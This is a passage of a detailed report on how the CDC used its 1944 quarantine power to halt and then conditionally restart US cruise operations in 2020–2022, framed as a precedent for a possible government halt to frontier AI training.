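# The CDC's No Sail Order: Shutting Down the US Cruise Industry by Emergency Order, 2020–2022

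## What power did the CDC use, and on what industry?

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US federal public health agency, used the No Sail Order to suspend cruise ship operations in US waters at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. It issued the order on 14 March 2020, after outbreaks on two ships, the Diamond Princess and the Grand Princess. A day earlier, the industry's main trade body, Cruise Lines International Association (CLIA), had announced that its members would voluntarily stop sailing from US ports for 30 days, and the CDC's *No Sail Order and Suspension of Further Embarkation* (2020) applied only to ships outside this suspension. The CDC extended the order three times, to 31 October 2020, then replaced it with the Conditional Sailing Order, formally titled *Framework for Conditional Sailing and Initial Phase COVID-19 Testing Requirements* (2020). The new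 order set out a four-phase return to service, ending with passenger voyages under restrictions. Passengers returned in June 2021, after what Schuler (2022), in *CDC Ends Cruise Ship COVID-19 Program*, called a 15-month standstill. That same month, in a suit brought by Florida, a federal judge barred the CDC from enforcing the Conditional Sailing Order in that state.

In 2020 the CDC stopped the cruise industry under a 1944 statute, without a new act of Congress. The case is relevant to whether the US government could order a halt to frontier AI training, the development runs that produce the most capable AI models. How far the example applies to AI depends on the power the CDC had and the industry it stopped.

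| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 March 2020 | CLIA announces the voluntary suspension |
| 14 March 2020 | CDC issues the No Sail Order |
| 15 April, 16 July and 30 September 2020 | CDC extends the order, the last time to 31 October |
| 30 October 2020 | CDC issues the Conditional Sailing Order |
| Early April 2021 | Florida sues |
| 18 June 2021 | A federal district court grants Florida a preliminary injunction |
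| 17 July 2021 | The court of appeals stays the injunction |
| 23 July 2021 | The court of appeals withdraws its stay, and the injunction takes effect |
| 1 November 2021 | A narrower version of the Conditional Sailing Order takes effect |
| 15 January 2022 | The order expires and a voluntary programme follows |
| 18 July 2022 | CDC ends its cruise programme |

The entries for 2021 use three legal terms. The Administrative Procedure Act is the US statute governing how federal agencies make rules, ordinarily with public notice and a comment period, and it lets courts set aside unlawful agency action. A preliminary injunction is a court order that blocks an action while a lawsuit over it continues. A stay suspends a court order, often while a higher court hears an appeal. Howe reported in *Florida asks court to lift CDC restrictions on cruise industry* that the appeals court issued two orders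 with opposite effects six days apart in July 2021.

The injunction covered only Florida, so the CDC kept the order binding in other states in its *Temporary Extension and Modification of Framework for Conditional Sailing Order* (2021). Florida's ships could follow the same rules voluntarily. In 2022 the rules became voluntary everywhere. The CDC asked cruise lines to opt in by 18 February and closed the programme five months later, according to Fox Business' *CDC no longer reporting COVID-19 cases on cruise ships to the public*.

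### The quarantine power

The cruise orders rested on Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act (42 U.S.C. § 264). Its first sentence authorises the Surgeon General, with the approval of the responsible cabinet secretary, to make and enforce regulations that "in his judgment are necessary" to keep communicable diseases from entering the country or spreading between states. The second sentence gives examples of measures the Surgeon General may use to carry them out: inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination, and the destruction of animals or articles so infected or contaminated that they could infect people. The list ends with "and other measures", and Florida and the CDC later disputed how much that phrase adds to it.

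The Surgeon General no longer holds this power. A 1966 reorganisation moved the office's functions to the cabinet secretary now called the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The secretary delegated responsibility for the quarantine regulations to the Director of the CDC, as the CDC's *Control of Communicable Diseases* explains, and the Director issued the cruise orders.

Section 361 limits power over people more tightly than power over things. Regulations may allow a person to be detained only to stop a disease that the President has named in an executive order. The list includes cholera, plague, smallpox and "severe acute respiratory syndromes", which the CDC took to cover COVID-19.

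A companion provision, Section 365 of the U.S. Code, *Quarantine duties of consular and other officers*, requires customs and Coast Guard officers to help enforce quarantine rules. Under the first order in 2020, a ship needed Coast Guard approval, given in consultation with the CDC, even to shift berths. The orders also carried criminal penalties, but the CDC wrote in 2021 that it did not intend to rely mainly on them. It expected the companies to comply and the Coast Guard to support the agency.

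Section 361 works through regulations, and those the CDC used fall into two sets within Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR). Part 70 deals with disease that moves from one state to another, and Part 71 with disease that arrives from abroad. Each asks the Director for a finding before he or she acts:

- Under 42 CFR 70.2, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Measures in the event of inadequate local control*, the Director must determine that a state's own measures are insufficient to stop a disease from spreading to other states. The Director may then take whatever measures he or she "deems reasonably necessary", a phrase that a list much like the one in Section 361 follows.
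- Under 42 CFR 71.32(b), as the CDC applied it in March 2020, the Director needs grounds for a reasonable belief that a ship is or may be infected or contaminated with one of the diseases on the President's list.

The CDC acted through a third regulation, 42 CFR 71.31(b), which provides for "controlled free pratique." Free pratique is permission for a ship to enter a port, disembark people and begin operating, and the controlled form adds conditions to that permission. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, the Director may hold a ship until it has met the measures needed to keep disease out, or may let it in on stated conditions and still send officers aboard to inspect people and records. These rules predate the pandemic, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) already contained the definition.

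The CDC expanded these conditions in 2020. From April, it let a cruise ship operate in US waters only if its operator had submitted a plan for preventing and handling COVID-19 on board. The Conditional Sailing Order went further by making controlled free pratique depend on its framework of tests, trial voyages and certificates. This turned a port clearance for a single ship into something close to an operating licence for a fleet. The order also covered ships outside US waters if their operators meant to bring them back while it was in force.

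The Secretary of Health and Human Services declared a public health emergency on 31 January 2020, six weeks before the first cruise order. The declaration was a separate legal act, and the CDC's general power under Section 361 does not depend on one. The CDC tied its orders to the declaration to limit how long they could last. According to a summary by the law firm Lane Powell, the April 2020 extension would end when the declaration expired, when the CDC rescinded or modified the order, or 100 days after publication, whichever came first. The CDC (2020) set the same three end conditions for the Conditional Sailing Order, with 1 November 2021 as the fixed date, and the last extension moved that date to 15 January 2022. The declaration outlasted all of the orders, each of which ran until its fixed date or until the CDC replaced it.

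### How the CDC had dealt with cruise ships before

For decades the CDC had used Section 361 on cruise ships mainly to keep food, water and surfaces clean. Its Vessel Sanitation Program, which aims to control gastrointestinal illness on board, is based on that section, according to the CDC's *About the Vessel Sanitation Program*. According to one CDC publication, the agency set up the program in the early 1970s, after several major outbreaks, "as a cooperative activity with the cruise ship industry". Another gives the founding year as 1975.

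Under the CDC's *Vessel Sanitation Program* (2025), every ship that carries 13 or more passengers and calls at a US port on an international voyage gets two unannounced inspections a year. Inspectors score each ship. In 2004 the CDC counted 86 or higher as acceptable and published the results monthly in what the trade called the Green Sheet. The programme also inspects ships under construction, trains crew and investigates outbreaks. Owners pay inspection fees based on the ship's tonnage, and in the mid-2000s it was the only CDC programme funded entirely by such fees.

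In April 1986 the CDC was replacing routine ship inspections with self-inspection by the cruise lines, according to Cruise Industry News' *CDC Discontinues Vessel Inspections* (1986). It would still inspect after a serious outbreak or a passenger complaint, and when a new, renovated or repositioned ship began sailing from the United States. The CDC explained that the industry and the travelling public had become more alert to shipboard sanitation, but the chief of the inspection programme in Miami reported that the share of ships passing had dropped from 70 to 60 percent in a year. The routine inspections later resumed, and by 2004 the programme covered more than 140 ships.

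By 2020 the CDC knew the ships and the companies well through its hygiene inspections of individual ships. Over the previous decade or so, it had widened these inspections to cover hazards such as Legionella, pools and air quality, according to the CDC's *VSP Mission Revision Announced at 2024 Annual Meeting*. The cruise orders, however, came from a different part of the agency, the Division of Global Migration and Quarantine, which handles most of the quarantine power.

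### The industry in early 2020

Cruising was a large business with few owners. Lane Powell reported in 2020 that CLIA, the industry's own trade body, put cruising's worldwide output at more than $150 billion and its jobs at over 1.17 million. The largest ships carried more than 4,000 passengers and crew. Passengers were older than most travellers. The CDC, citing trade publications, said 51 percent were over 50.

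The US cruise market was concentrated, so the CDC had to reach only a few companies. In October 2021, the Conditional Sailing Order covered 83 ships, and the CDC listed 16 brands that had filed the port agreements the order required. Three parent companies owned nine of those brands: Carnival Corporation owned Carnival, Holland America and Princess; Royal Caribbean Group owned Royal Caribbean International, Celebrity and Silversea; and Norwegian Cruise Line Holdings owned Norwegian, Oceania and Regent Seven Seas. The other seven brands included Disney, MSC, Viking and Virgin. Many ships had not yet returned to US waters, so the list is not a full count of the industry before the pandemic.

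Cruise ships also needed home ports, where cruises begin and end. The agreements of October 2021 covered 17 of these ports, including five in Florida: Miami, Port Everglades, Port Canaveral, Tampa Bay and Palm Beach. Nearly two-thirds of the people who boarded a cruise in the United States in 2019 did so in Florida, as Howe noted, and ten major cruise lines had their headquarters there. Florida therefore had more to lose than any other state, and an injunction limited to Florida still affected most of the market.

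Almost none of the ships flew the American flag. When the CDC narrowed its order to foreign-flagged ships in late 2021, it found only one operator under the order that fell entirely outside the new definition, a company that ran ships on interstate waterways. A second operator had a single US-flagged ship, which sailed among the Hawaiian islands. US law does not let a foreign-flagged passenger ship travel between US ports without stopping at a foreign one, so a cruise from Miami usually returns as an arrival from abroad, which brings it under Part 71 of the quarantine regulations. In 2021 the CDC took the position that Part 71 alone gave it enough authority over such ships.

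State governments had little control over cruise ships. The CDC said local health departments saw health on the ships as mainly a federal matter and had no staff to spare for it during the pandemic. The agency named 27 states and five territories where foreign-flagged ships called, and knew of no maritime health programme in any of them that could replace its own. Federal power was also limited, because the ships could leave US waters. Some carried passengers in other countries while the Conditional Sailing Order was in force, and by the autumn of 2021 the CDC had written a shorter procedure for bringing such ships back.

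The crews were mostly foreign as well. They lived on board in small, crowded quarters and often stayed on from one cruise to the next, and some moved between ships. After the cruises stopped and the passengers went home, many crew members remained on the idle ships, often far from their own countries, and needed the CDC's permission to go ashore.

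## What did the No Sail Orders require?

Most of the order of 14 March 2020 set out the CDC's evidence. The order applied to commercial passenger ships in waters under US jurisdiction that could carry at least 250 passengers and crew combined, on trips that kept passengers or crew aboard overnight or for 24 hours. It did not cover cargo ships, because the CDC saw much more risk in contact between people than in contact with objects. It also excluded government vessels and ships providing only essential services, such as medical care.

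The CDC based the threshold of 250 on evidence about crowded settings in general, and on the fact that distancing gets harder with more people aboard. But some of its evidence came from smaller ships. A Nile cruise with 171 people aboard had produced 45 confirmed cases, and the virus had spread on six similar ships that carried about 100 passengers each. The CDC concluded that moderate-sized ships also posed a substantial risk, but it left them free to sail in US waters.

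### The findings and the evidence

The quarantine regulations required the CDC's Director, Robert Redfield, to make findings before he acted. Under 42 CFR 71.32(b), he found reason to believe that cruise ships "are or may become infected or contaminated" with a disease on the President's list. He made this finding for cruise ships as a class, based on outbreaks on a few of them. Under 42 CFR 70.2, he determined that state and local measures could not stop the disease from spreading between states. He argued that the pandemic was by nature international and interstate, so neither the industry nor any single state could control it. He did not go through individual states' measures.

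Much of the evidence came from the Diamond Princess, which Japanese authorities had quarantined in Yokohama. After a passenger who had left the ship tested positive, more than 700 others from the ship tested positive within three weeks. About half of the infected passengers had no symptoms when they were diagnosed, so looking for sick people was not a reliable way to find infections on a ship. In March, the CDC knew of at least six deaths. By July, it counted nine deaths and 712 infections among 3,711 people.

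The Grand Princess outbreak showed how infection could pass from one cruise to the next. On 4 March, officials in Placer County, California, reported the death of a passenger who had sailed on the ship in February. Most of the crew and 68 passengers from that voyage had stayed aboard for the next one, and by the time of the order, 22 crew members and eight passengers from the second voyage had tested positive. The federal government had to take the American passengers, whose median age was 66, off the ship and quarantine them on four military bases.

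The CDC also said that ships in general were risky because of their buffets, small cabins, and objects that many people touched, such as playing cards and slot machine levers. Quarantine on board could start only after someone had identified an infection, and crew members had to work through it to keep the ship safe. Passengers then scattered to their home towns. The CDC did not estimate how many infections the ships had caused ashore, and the only possible case it mentioned was that of a healthcare worker.

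### The eight commands

The order ends with eight numbered paragraphs. Six put duties on the operator, a term that the CDC later defined to include both the captain and the cruise line:

1. Let passengers and crew off only as the Coast Guard directed, in consultation with the CDC.
2. Take no crew member back aboard without the Coast Guard's approval.
3. Board no new passengers or crew without approval from the Coast Guard or another federal authority.
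4. Neither start nor continue operations without approval. Operations included moving to anchor and discharging waste.
5. Follow the CDC's health precautions while in port.
6. Comply with federal instructions on health measures, which could mean handing over passenger lists and logs or collecting samples for testing.

The last two paragraphs limit these duties. Officials could still board the ship, and the ship could still take on stores under CDC supervision. The crew could also do whatever was necessary to keep the ship seaworthy and the harbour safe.

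The third and fourth requirements stopped cruises by making every boarding and movement depend on permission, which the government could in principle have granted. None of the eight requirements banned cruises outright. The CDC described the order as a "necessary pause in operations", during which the industry and health authorities would work out a plan against the virus.

### Why the order exempted most of the industry

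The CDC exempted any ship that voluntarily suspended operations "for the period of this Order". CLIA's members had announced their 30-day suspension the day before, and several other lines had followed them. According to the CDC, these companies made up a large majority of the industry. On its first day, the No Sail Order therefore applied only to companies that had not suspended operations. The CDC did not name those companies or count their ships.

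A company was exempt only while it stayed idle. If it resumed sailing, the existing order would have applied at once. The order therefore gave legal force to what had been a promise among competitors, and it prevented any line that kept sailing from picking up customers while the others waited. The CDC also avoided a fight with companies that were already doing what it wanted, and it praised CLIA's decision at some length.

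But the requirements for landing passengers, moving crew and reporting to the CDC did not apply to the exempt ships, even though many of them still had people on board. The order's length was also unclear, because its text refers to a "period described below" but never describes one. The Washington Examiner's *White House blocked CDC 'no sail' policy extension into 2021* (2020) gave the length as 30 days, the same as CLIA's pause.

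### What changed in April

Over the following weeks, cruise companies and governments got more than 250,000 passengers off more than 120 ships. That left 114 ships in or near US ports with over 93,000 crew aboard, according to the CDC's *Modification and Extension of No Sail Order and Other Measures*, a version of the first extension dated 8 April. Outbreaks continued on some ships. At least 88 crew were ill on two Costa Cruises ships, and 11 of them had gone to a Miami hospital for critical care. On Holland America's Zaandam, at least 250 people had fallen ill and four passengers had died, one of them from another cause.

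The extension, which took effect on 15 April, also covered ships that the March order had exempted because their owners had stopped cruises voluntarily. By then, the CDC's main problem had shifted from passengers boarding new cruises to crews falling ill on idle ships and needing hospital beds on land.

It therefore demanded a response plan from each operator, as a condition of controlled free pratique, the conditional port clearance described earlier. Operators had seven days from the signing of the order to write the plan and put it into effect. The plan had to cover 14 subjects, including:

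- weekly reports to the CDC on illness, and daily reports of new cases while the ship was in US waters;
- enough medical staff and equipment to give infected people a hospital level of care on board;
- a way to help a stricken ship with the industry's own resources, for example by sending other ships to serve as hospital, quarantine and living quarters;
- private or chartered transport to take people home, since the CDC prohibited commercial flights.

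The companies had to manage all this "without resource burden on Federal, State, or local governments". CLIA had already offered something similar in an early draft plan, in which it promised to provide five ships as temporary housing and to be ready within seven days. It sent a new draft on 3 April, but the CDC judged that it left too many questions unanswered, including how the industry would care for the critically ill. The agency pointed out that the ships flew foreign flags and sailed in international waters, and it wanted their owners to look after their own crews.

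The version of 8 April would have lasted up to 120 days, with a possible extension of up to 120 more. Before publication, the CDC shortened the term to 100 days. This set the end date at 24 July, which matches the date in Travel Market Report's *CDC Extends Ocean Cruise Ban Through at Least September* (2020).

In April, and again in July and September, the CDC also maintained that its order was an emergency action and not a "rule" under the Administrative Procedure Act. In case that was wrong, it added that the emergency gave it good cause to skip public notice and comment.

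### The July and September extensions

The CDC renewed the order on 16 July, eight days before it would have lapsed, and again on 30 September. Both times it kept the earlier requirements largely intact and added new ones.

| | 14 March | 15 April | 16 July | 30 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines that had stopped voluntarily | Exempt | Covered | Covered | Covered, in express words |
| Main addition | Approval for boarding and movement | Response plans | Crew testing, colour codes, ships abroad that planned to return | Few new duties |
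| Fixed end date | None in the text | 24 July | 30 September | 31 October |
| CLIA's own pause at that time | 30 days from 13 March | First 30 days over | To 15 September | To 31 October |
| Cumulative cases and deaths | Single outbreaks only | Single outbreaks only | 2,973 and 34 | 3,689 and 41 |
| Cumulative outbreaks | No total | No total | 99 | 102 |

From April on, each order would expire on a fixed date unless the public health emergency ended or the Director lifted the order first.

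In July the CDC extended the order to ships outside US waters whose operators meant to bring them back while it was in force. These ships had to follow the rules outside US waters too, because some operators had planned to apply distancing only while in US waters. The CDC also made testing crews for the virus a condition of operating. It had recommended testing before, but according to the CDC's *No Sail Order and Suspension of Further Embarkation; Second Modification and Extension* (2020), only 20 of the 49 ships then operating or planning to operate in US waters were known to have done any. On four Royal Caribbean ships that had reported no illness among their crews for at least 28 days, 55 crew members tested positive when they landed in countries that tested arrivals.

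By 29 April, seven operators had submitted response plans covering about 95 percent of the ships under the order, but none of the plans was complete. Some left out how much protective equipment the ships carried, and others did not provide for isolating crew members with symptoms or closing the self-service buffets. The CDC set up a unit of 30 specialists to handle the plans. Most needed two full rounds of review, and one went through seven. By 10 July, nearly three months after the order took effect, only Bahamas Paradise Cruise Line had a plan that met every requirement, and it was operating a single ship.

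By September the CDC reported that all five operators with ships still in US waters had acceptable plans. The improvement was partly due to Carnival Corporation, Virgin Voyages and Windstar withdrawing their ships, which led the CDC to put their plans aside. Of the 108 ships in US waters in mid-April, 31 remained.

### What the case counts measure

The case totals in the July and September orders are less precise than they look. Of the 2,973 cases reported by 10 July, laboratories had confirmed 958. The other 2,015, about two-thirds of the total, were suspected or probable. The CDC's category of "COVID-like illness" included any acute respiratory illness, influenza-like illness or pneumonia. The agency had reason to count broadly, because few ships could test routinely.

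The CDC wrote of 99 outbreaks "on 123 different cruise ships" and concluded that the virus had affected 80 percent of the ships in US jurisdiction. Since 99 is 80 percent of 123, 123 appears to be the total number of ships in US jurisdiction, and 99 the number that had an outbreak. The September figures, 102 and 124, follow the same pattern.

Between the two orders the total rose by 716 cases and seven deaths, although no passengers were aboard. By 10 July, ships in US jurisdiction had reported 4,590 crew tests since mid-April, 281 of them positive. By 28 September the totals were 6,088 tests and 294 positives, so the last 1,498 tests had found only 13 more infections. Many of the 716 added cases were therefore probably illnesses without a positive test, or older cases that reached the CDC late.

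A *Miami Herald* investigation linked more than 3,800 cases and 110 deaths to 86 oceangoing ships, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *White House blocks CDC order to keep cruise ships docked until February* (2020). That death toll was more than twice the CDC's. The difference may be partly because the CDC counted only ships under US jurisdiction and had no official figures for the Ruby Princess and the Costa Luminosa, two badly hit ships that docked abroad.

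The burden on health departments was easier to document. From mid-March to mid-April, the CDC sent health authorities 27 notifications about outbreaks on cruise ships, covering more than 11,000 passengers whose contacts needed tracing. That was more people than all its flight investigations had identified since the pandemic began.

### A different case for waiting

In July the CDC had based its case mainly on the companies' failures, but by September it could no longer do so. The CDC's *No Sail Order and Suspension of Further Embarkation; Third Modification and Extension* (2020) records that its staff had checked 11 ships since the July order and found the operators following the rules. The agency now relied on infections on cruises that had restarted. In Norway, 41 crew members and 21 passengers caught the virus over two July voyages of the MS Roald Amundsen, although its owner, Hurtigruten,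 had halved the ship's capacity and closed the self-service buffet. Hurtigruten later admitted that it had broken its own procedures, including those for quarantining foreign crew. In Alaska, a passenger on a ship below the 250-person threshold tested positive after testing negative on boarding, and the operator cancelled the rest of its season there.

The CDC described two crew members who had joined a ship in the United States after negative tests at home. One died in his cabin about nine hours after boarding, and a test after his death was positive. His family reported that he had a cough before travelling, which he had not disclosed. The other developed symptoms during his 14-day quarantine and was the only infected person among 174 crew. The CDC concluded that companies could not use a test to replace or shorten quarantine.

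The CDC also wanted time to review the almost 13,000 public comments it had received by 21 September. In July it had asked the public how cruises might resume safely, and whether each company should name an official who would accept legal responsibility for failing to protect public health.

### Did the industry's own pause last longer?

CLIA's first suspension covered 30 days from 13 March. It announced another on 19 June, to run until 15 September, and in August announced what it called its third, to run until 31 October. Going by that numbering, CLIA had no pledge covering all its members between mid-April and 19 June. The exemption had also ended by then, so only the order bound the whole industry during those two months.

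After that, CLIA and the CDC took turns extending their dates. In June CLIA committed its members to stay in port until 53 days after the end of the order then in force. In July the CDC welcomed CLIA's decision and extended the order to 15 days past CLIA's date (CDC, 2020). In August CLIA moved its date to 31 October, a month after the CDC's, and in September the CDC extended the order to the same day.

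The last voluntary pause that the trade body announced before the September order was to end on 31 October, the same day as the order. Cunard, Crystal, Oceania, Viking and Windstar had also cancelled some later voyages from US ports, and Holland America and Princess had cancelled theirs until 15 December. From June onward, most of the ships that the order kept in port had owners who had already decided not to sail.

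When the CDC extended the order in July and again in September, it justified doing so by noting that not every operator belonged to CLIA or had made a similar promise not to carry passengers. It had made the same argument about holdouts in March, but the order now covered every operator. The wider coverage mattered more for the crews, since a company's promise not to carry passengers did not oblige it to isolate or test crew members still on its ships.

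### The dispute over the date

On 29 September, a day before the July extension ran out, the White House coronavirus task force met in the Situation Room. Redfield argued that the ban should continue until February 2021. Axios' *Scoop* (2020), which relied on unnamed participants, reported that Vice President Mike Pence, who chaired the meeting, told him the administration would instead extend the ban to 31 October. Industry representatives would meet the administration that Friday to explain how they would reduce the risk.

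Other outlets reported much the same. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *White House kills CDC plan to extend ban on cruise ships* (2020), also citing an unnamed senior federal health official, gave Redfield's date as mid-February. A congressional statement in Cruise Industry News' *Expanding Probe Into Interference in CDC No Sail Order* (2020) cited press reports that gave the date as 15 February.

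Administration officials disagreed about the motive. Health officials complained privately that the White House was thinking of Florida, where the cruise industry was a major employer and polls for the November presidential election were tied. A White House spokesman denied that politics played any part. Another senior official told Axios that the task force had weighed the effects on public health against those on the economy.

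Redfield later confirmed the main point in an interview with the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a Democratic-led House panel that published its findings in 2022. He recalled asking for an extension to March 2021 because "human life was dependent on it", and testified that "the Vice President made the decision". The panel added that the decision followed lobbying by the cruise industry and its allies, but its summary does not quote Redfield on this. The discrepancy between February and March may be a slip of memory, or it may reflect a second argument in October about whether to let the order lapse.

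Redfield's testimony is more credible than the anonymous accounts because he had been appointed under Trump and had little to gain from the story. The quarantine regulations leave the decision to the CDC's Director, and the September order gives the findings as his, but his testimony shows that in practice he could not set the end date himself. The CDC wrote that it was too early to judge the industry's safety proposals and that it needed time to review the 13,000 comments, but these reasons do not explain why the wait was one month.

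Within two weeks, on 13 October, Maloney (2020), a House Democrat who was already investigating the industry's handling of the outbreaks, wrote to Redfield asking for the CDC's records. His letter slightly misstates the CDC's five percent figure, giving it as the share of crew members who had tested positive rather than the share of tests that were positive.

### How the government enforced the orders

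The Coast Guard controlled the ships from day to day. Operators needed Coast Guard approval to let anyone board, and from July they also had to send it advance notice of arrival whenever a ship was in US waters. The CDC named no penalties in the March order. In the extensions, it listed the federal provisions it could use, including those on criminal fines, and said that the order overrode any conflicting state law.

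In practice it wrote letters. The July order describes four companies' cases in detail and mentions no fine or prosecution in any of them.

Holland America received a notice of "potential non-compliance" on 29 April, after a crew member tried to leave the Oosterdam in Los Angeles although the company had not certified that it had taken precautions. Six federal, state and local agencies became involved, including the Los Angeles police. The company blamed confusion between the ship's staff and its port agents.

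Royal Caribbean told the CDC on 13 May that it believed it was fully compliant. A week later it filed paperwork for 64 transfers of crew between ships that had already taken place. It had first described the crew members as recovered from COVID-19, but later acknowledged that they had not met the CDC's criteria for recovery. Royal Caribbean said it had misread the guidance.

Norwegian Cruise Line Holdings argued with the CDC for longer. When the CDC asked in May about reports of unmasked crew and self-service buffets, the company replied that it had exceeded the guidance "by not just asking but encouraging" crew to cover their faces. The CDC sent a second notice on 2 July. Within a week Norwegian had made masks compulsory, ended self-service meals and set up "mask patrols" of security staff who could send people back to their cabins.

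Disney Cruise Line had the worst outbreak of the four. The outbreak on the Disney Wonder lasted ten weeks, with 229 confirmed cases among the crew and another 43 cases of COVID-like illness. The CDC objected that the ship had mixed the cabins of sick and healthy people. Disney answered that it had too few vacant rooms with balconies, and that some essential workers had stayed on duty until their test results came back.

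So the letters worked, though slowly, on companies that wanted to return to US ports. They also took up a lot of staff time, and by 10 July the CDC had spent an estimated 38,000 person-hours on cruise ships. A company could escape most of this pressure by withdrawing its ships, as Carnival did. Carnival told the CDC in May and again in June that it had no ships in US waters and expected none back before the order ended.

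### The crews who stayed aboard

The orders governed how crew members lived on the ship and how they could leave it. The CDC let them go home if the company attested that it would keep them off commercial transport, screen them for illness, provide masks and tell them to stay at home for 14 days after arrival. In most cases, the company had to find and pay for a chartered flight.

Over 14,000 crew members were still on board in July, four months after the cruises had stopped. The CDC attributed the delay to a shortage of charter flights, the cost to cruise lines, and countries that refused to take back their own citizens. It also conceded that its process was "cumbersome and labor intensive". CDC (2020) explained on a page for travellers that emergency medical evacuations did not need its approval, and gave an email address where crew members could report concerns about their ship.

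Conditions for crew depended on their ship's colour code. A ship was green if it had gone 28 days without a confirmed case or COVID-like illness among the crew and had quarantined anyone who joined from land. Its crew could then gather again, use the bars and gyms, and fly home on commercial airlines. On a red ship, crew members had to stay in their cabins as much as possible outside working hours. A ship could turn red because of a single case, or because its operator had missed one weekly report in the previous four weeks. A green ship with a new suspected case became yellow and lost access to commercial flights while the crew waited for test results. A crew member's journey home could therefore depend on the health of everyone else aboard and on the company's reporting. The code also gave companies a financial reason to keep infection down, because they did not have to arrange charter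 flights for crew on green ships.

By 10 July the CDC had helped about 8,825 crew members get home by non-commercial means, 314 of them US citizens or residents. By late September the total was only about 8,990, but this excludes commercial flights, which some crew had by then become eligible to take. The crew still aboard in July and those the CDC had helped get home by then totaled about 23,000, a quarter of the 93,000 on the ships in April. Most of the rest were presumably aboard when the companies moved their ships out of US waters. The CDC's figures do not show when they got home.

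## How were cruises allowed to restart?

The Conditional Sailing Order of 30 October 2020 kept the ban on passenger cruises but let a cruise line free each ship from it by earning a certificate. The order covered the same ships as the No Sail Order. Its four phases were crew testing, simulated voyages, certification, and passenger voyages under restrictions.

CLIA welcomed the order. Its president, Kelly Craighead, was "optimistic that it is an important step", according to The Maritime Executive's *CDC Issues Framework for Resuming Cruise Ship Passenger Operations* (2020). The article also noted that nobody knew how long the process would take. The first ship took almost eight months to restart, and did so by skipping the simulated voyage.

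### The case for phases

The CDC had considered two simpler options. It rejected letting ships sail without oversight because it feared that infected crew members without symptoms would carry the virus from one voyage to the next, and that passengers would take it home. It rejected issuing more No Sail Orders because they treated every company alike, while the new order let companies that controlled infection well move ahead of their competitors.

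To show that ships were unusually dangerous, the CDC cited a study of the Diamond Princess by Rocklöv and colleagues in the *Journal of Travel Medicine*. They estimated that before the quarantine each infected person aboard had infected about 15 others, roughly four times the figure for Wuhan early in the pandemic, and attributed the difference to crowding. The CDC added that the virus had kept spreading on ships with few people left aboard, so carrying fewer passengers would not be enough. But the estimate describes a ship before its quarantine, so the CDC could not use it to determine how risky a cruise would be with testing, masks and distancing.

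The CDC also argued on economic grounds that passengers had no good way to judge how well a company's precautions protected them, especially from infected people without symptoms. The agency called this a market failure and argued that public oversight would correct it.

Some companies had already sought outside advice. Royal Caribbean Group and Norwegian Cruise Line Holdings had set up the Healthy Sail Panel, a group of experts from several disciplines. Its chairmen were Michael Leavitt, a former Secretary of Health and Human Services, and Scott Gottlieb, a former commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration. MSC Cruises had its own panel, and Carnival had co-hosted a scientific summit on COVID-19. The CDC called these efforts encouraging, but it wanted the same minimum standards for every company, which a panel set up by two of them could not impose.

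About 75 percent of the nearly 13,000 responses to the CDC's July request for public comment favoured a return to cruising, most of them with stronger health measures. The other quarter wanted to wait until a vaccine was widely available. Around 90 percent favoured carrying fewer people, 85 percent wanted passengers to wear masks, and 74 percent wanted tests before boarding. The respondents chose to write in and included cruise companies, ports and past passengers, so the figures do not measure general opinion. The CDC issued the new order less than six weeks after the comment period closed, so the consultation explains little of the much longer wait that followed.

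### Testing the crew

Before a cruise ship could carry passengers, its operator first needed a response plan that the CDC had accepted under the No Sail Order. The operator then had 60 days, until 29 December 2020 if the ship was already in US waters, to swab every crew member and have a CDC-approved laboratory ashore test the samples.

In the same period the operator had to install rapid testing equipment on board so that medical staff could test anyone with symptoms and their close contacts. It also had to test new crew members as they joined and quarantine them for 14 days. After the 60 days, it had to test the whole crew every week unless the CDC set another interval. An operator bringing a ship back from abroad had to report illness on board for the 28 days before arrival, and its 60 days started only after that.

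By then, infection had almost vanished from the ships that had stayed in US waters. Between 28 September and 30 October, the CDC's running totals rose by 637 crew tests but only two positive results. The greater risk came from the crew whom companies would have to bring in before carrying passengers again.

The CDC was still changing the rules for this phase six days before the 60-day deadline. On 23 December it approved more types of test, according to the revision log in its *Technical Instructions for Mitigation of COVID-19 Among Cruise Ship Crew* (2021).

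### Agreements with the ports

Next, the operator needed written approval from every US port where the ship would dock and from the local health authorities there. The approval had to include three agreements: one with hospitals that would treat people from the ship, one for housing ashore where infected people could isolate and their contacts could quarantine, and one with the port on how many ships could use it, so that an outbreak would not overwhelm local services.

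A single port or health department could therefore keep a ship out. The agreements also created a lot of work for health departments that were already short-staffed.

The October order gave only these outlines. The CDC's *Checklist for Port and Local Health Authorities* (2021) shows the details the agency later added. The chief executive, chief compliance officer and most senior medical officer of the cruise company had to sign the agreement, along with their counterparts at every parent company. The agreement had to name each ship, fix the hours when it could dock, and include a plan for outbreaks on several ships at once. A company that relied on one hospital needed a contract with a second. People leaving a ship and people boarding could not use the same enclosed parts of the terminal within 12 hours of each other. The company also had to present a plan and timetable for vaccinating its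 crew.

### The simulated voyage

Once its agreements were signed, the operator could ask the CDC for permission to hold a simulated voyage. It had to recruit adult volunteers and warn them in writing that the health measures were unproven. It could not reward them for taking part, although the CDC later decided that the free cruise did not count as a reward. On board, everyone would rehearse check-in, meals, entertainment, medical evacuations and moving sick people to isolation cabins.

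The CDC's *Technical Instructions for Simulated Voyages by Cruise Ship Operators* (2021) set the numerical requirements six months after the order. The voyage had to last two to seven days and carry at least 10 percent of the ship's planned number of passengers, which was 200 volunteers in the document's example. If 1.5 percent of the volunteers (three of the 200) or 1 percent of the crew caught the virus, the CDC could end the voyage and the operator would have to repeat it. The ship could not get its certificate unless at least 75 percent of the volunteers took another test three to five days after they went ashore.

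The operator then had to report any failures to the CDC and explain how it would fix them. CDC inspectors could watch remotely or sail with the ship. The CDC charged no fee for these inspections and gave no score (CDC, 2021).

In a letter to cruise lines on 5 May, the CDC (2021) said that the simulations would let crews and port staff practise and would show which procedures worked. They were better suited to practice, because with only a tenth of the passengers aboard, a company could find out whether its crew followed the procedures but would learn much less about how the virus might spread on a fuller ship. The CDC also required a simulation for every ship and did not count cruises that the company had already run abroad, though the company could mention in its report what it had learned from them.

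### The certificate and the first restricted voyages

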